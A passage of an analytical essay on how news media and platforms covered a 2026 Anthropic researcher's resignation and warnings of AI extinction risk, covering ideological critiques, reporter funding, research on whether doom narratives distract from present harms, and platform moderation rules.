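The coverage did become more sceptical. Later in September, CBS News broadcast *Will artificial intelligence really kill us all?* (2026), in which experts discussed whether to take the warnings seriously. But on 22 September, Linehan (2026) still found the coverage "uncomfortably short on answers" in an Irish Times column, *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* Some of this shortage may be unavoidable, because AI researchers disagree about the answers too.

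### The movement and the money

The philosopher Émile Torres thinks journalists don't know enough about the people they interview. *The Media Is Failing Us* (Torres, 2026) traces the race to build superintelligence, and much of the fear of it, to seven overlapping ideologies called TESCREAL. They include effective altruism and transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to transcend human biology. Torres belonged to the TESCREAL movement from 2009 to 2019 and describes its ultimate aim as a universe full of "posthuman" beings, many of them digital. In Torres's view, even an AI that did exactly what the movement wanted would probably end our species.

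Torres warns reporters about the term "existential risk". Nick Bostrom's 2002 definition includes anything that would wipe out intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. People disagree about what that potential is, so a reporter who hears of a 10% "existential risk" should ask whether the speaker means that everyone dies. Hubinger avoided this ambiguity by writing that AI could "kill all humans".

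But a source's philosophy doesn't settle whether people could control a superintelligent machine. Torres's prediction is also a catastrophic risk claim and needs the same scrutiny. Even if some executives would welcome posthumans, they might not be able to create them, and other people might not let humanity disappear.

Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* had already made a milder version of the complaint. It called for coverage to reflect the influence of effective altruism and of the rationalist community, which grew up around blogs about clear thinking. A few words would often be enough, such as "Soares, who runs an institute that campaigns against building superintelligence".

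The Tarbell Center pays some AI reporters, partly with money from Coefficient Giving. Its critics think this funding tilts coverage towards catastrophe.

A researcher could test for bias by comparing funded reporters with colleagues on the same beat at the same outlets. If both groups wrote about Coxon, the researcher could check how often each kept the word "could", quoted a sceptic or asked where Hubinger's number came from. A difference would be hard to interpret, because reporters who already worry about AI are more likely to apply for the funding. Even if there was no difference, the funding might have affected which stories the outlets covered.

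AI companies pay for journalism too. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to fund Axios's expansion into local news in four American cities, and many publishers license their articles to OpenAI. Tenbarge, Bode and Torres ask readers to pay for their newsletters, which gives them some reason to write what their subscribers enjoy. Davila Montenegro advises editors to disclose relevant interests without treating them as proof that anyone is insincere. Coxon's finances show why that is sensible. He gave up his shares by leaving two months before they vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), but that doesn't make his forecast more accurate.

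### Too much coverage or too little?

Some people who accept the warnings make the opposite complaint, that journalists dismissed the warnings for years and took notice only when a young employee went viral. Coverage since 2023 only partly supports this. In June 2023, according to Freethink, TIME put "THE END OF HUMANITY" on its cover, and another outlet compared evil AI robots to the Terminator. That month Laws, writing for the Columbia Journalism Review, asked the editor of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists how its newsroom covered AI as an existential threat.

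Attention then faded. By March 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* was describing extinction as a subject people had collectively stopped discussing. AI had become much more capable in the meantime, so the amount of coverage was a poor guide to the strength of the evidence. Journalists had neglected the subject for long stretches, but in 2023 at least, many were more credulous than dismissive.

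Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, argues that recent incidents justify fear and aggressive regulation. The word "deniers" is misleading because AI researchers don't agree about extinction the way climate scientists agree about the cause of global warming. A report can therefore quote both Hubinger and Marcus without creating false balance, though it would be inaccurate to treat either as speaking for the whole field.

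Researchers have measured coverage of AI in general better than coverage of extinction warnings. Brennen, Howard and Nielsen analysed articles from six British news outlets for *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018). Nearly 60% were about industry products, initiatives or announcements, and about a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. That fits Ball's complaint that the industry sets the terms, but the study predates ChatGPT. Horvathova noted in a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics that earlier research had largely neglected how AI is portrayed as an existential threat. Repeating the British study with coverage from September 2026 would show whether reporters relied on the industry for warnings as much as they once did for product launches.

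### Do extinction stories distract people?

Several critics think stories about extinction hide the harm AI is already doing. Marx (2026), in *The media has the AI threat all wrong*, wants reporters to stop wasting time on science fiction, and Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) calls extinction a fantasy that distracts from real damage. Ball cites the policy expert Jack Stilgoe, who says such claims may create a convenient smokescreen, intentionally or not. Bender told the BBC in May that AI companies were diverting attention from environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

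In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe make people less concerned about the harms AI causes now. In three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they showed people news headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, its immediate effects on society, or its benefits, then asked how worried they were about various dangers. Headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Overall, participants worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

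So people don't seem to worry less about deepfakes when they worry more about extinction. But the participants read a few headlines in a survey, which is very different from weeks of alarming coverage. The experiments also measured readers' concern, whereas Marx mainly complains about journalists' choices. A news programme that spends ten minutes on Coxon has ten fewer for everything else, even if viewers remain just as worried about fraud. Someone could estimate this loss by counting stories about AI fraud, deepfakes and biased software before and after 8 September. The count might even have gone up, if Coxon made editors more interested in AI generally.

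Alarming stories can also do harm by frightening people. Tenbarge received many messages from anxious readers after she shared a sceptical post about Coxon. TMZ's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Explains Why He Exposed A.I. Fears* (2026) at least reported his view that people didn't have to worry about AI wiping out the world yet. Hubinger's remark that present models posed little risk would have been even more reassuring, and almost any report that quoted his 10% figure could have included it.

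News outlets could easily have written an accurate headline, such as "Researcher quits Anthropic, says colleagues fear AI could kill everyone; safety lead puts risk above 10% in a decade." It is long, but it keeps the "could" and shows whose estimate it is. They could then have added in the article that most surveyed experts gave lower figures.

### Why platform rules seldom apply

The big platforms' misinformation rules single out subjects such as vaccines and elections, and a forecast that AI could kill everyone fits none of them. Meta's general rule on dangerous falsehoods is also hard to apply, because moderators have no official answer to check such a forecast against. No health agency judges claims about superintelligence, and the experts who advise governments on AI safety disagree about the risk.

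X clearly didn't suppress Coxon's post much, since it got 150 million views in two days. Hubinger's reply had 37 million by the time Marcus quoted it. But these figures don't show how X or any other platform treated similar posts from obscure accounts. Users often can't tell when a platform has demoted their posts, so even an absence of complaints would be weak evidence that no posts were demoted.

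When Coxon resigned, TikTok's rule on conspiracy theories about powerful groups was the one most likely to apply to a video repeating his thread. Coxon alleged no plot in forecasting extinction, but he also wrote that executives hid their fears from the press. A moderator could have read that as an accusation of secret, coordinated deception, though this would have been harsh, especially as Hubinger and Marks had just expressed the same fears in public.

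Community Notes are a better fit, because users can add context without deciding whether the forecast is right. A note under Coxon's post could have linked to a survey of experts or to Hubinger's comment about present models. But it would probably have come too late, since notes usually take about a day to appear and Fortune reported that Coxon's posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight. Raters might also have disagreed about whether the post needed a note, in which case X would not have shown one.

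Notes and fact-checks would have been more useful for correcting the errors that spread alongside the warning. A fact-checker could establish how long Coxon worked at each company, or that he never said AI would certainly kill everyone by 2030. If someone used his forecast to call for attacks on AI researchers, a platform could remove the post for inciting violence without taking a position on AI.

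Software that tracks harm from AI can record a warning as if it were an event. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news about such harm. The monitor's entry *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), which has a summary written by AI, labels Coxon's resignation an AI "incident or hazard", although no AI system had done anything in the story. Anyone who counted such entries to see whether AI was becoming more dangerous would be including some warnings in the count.
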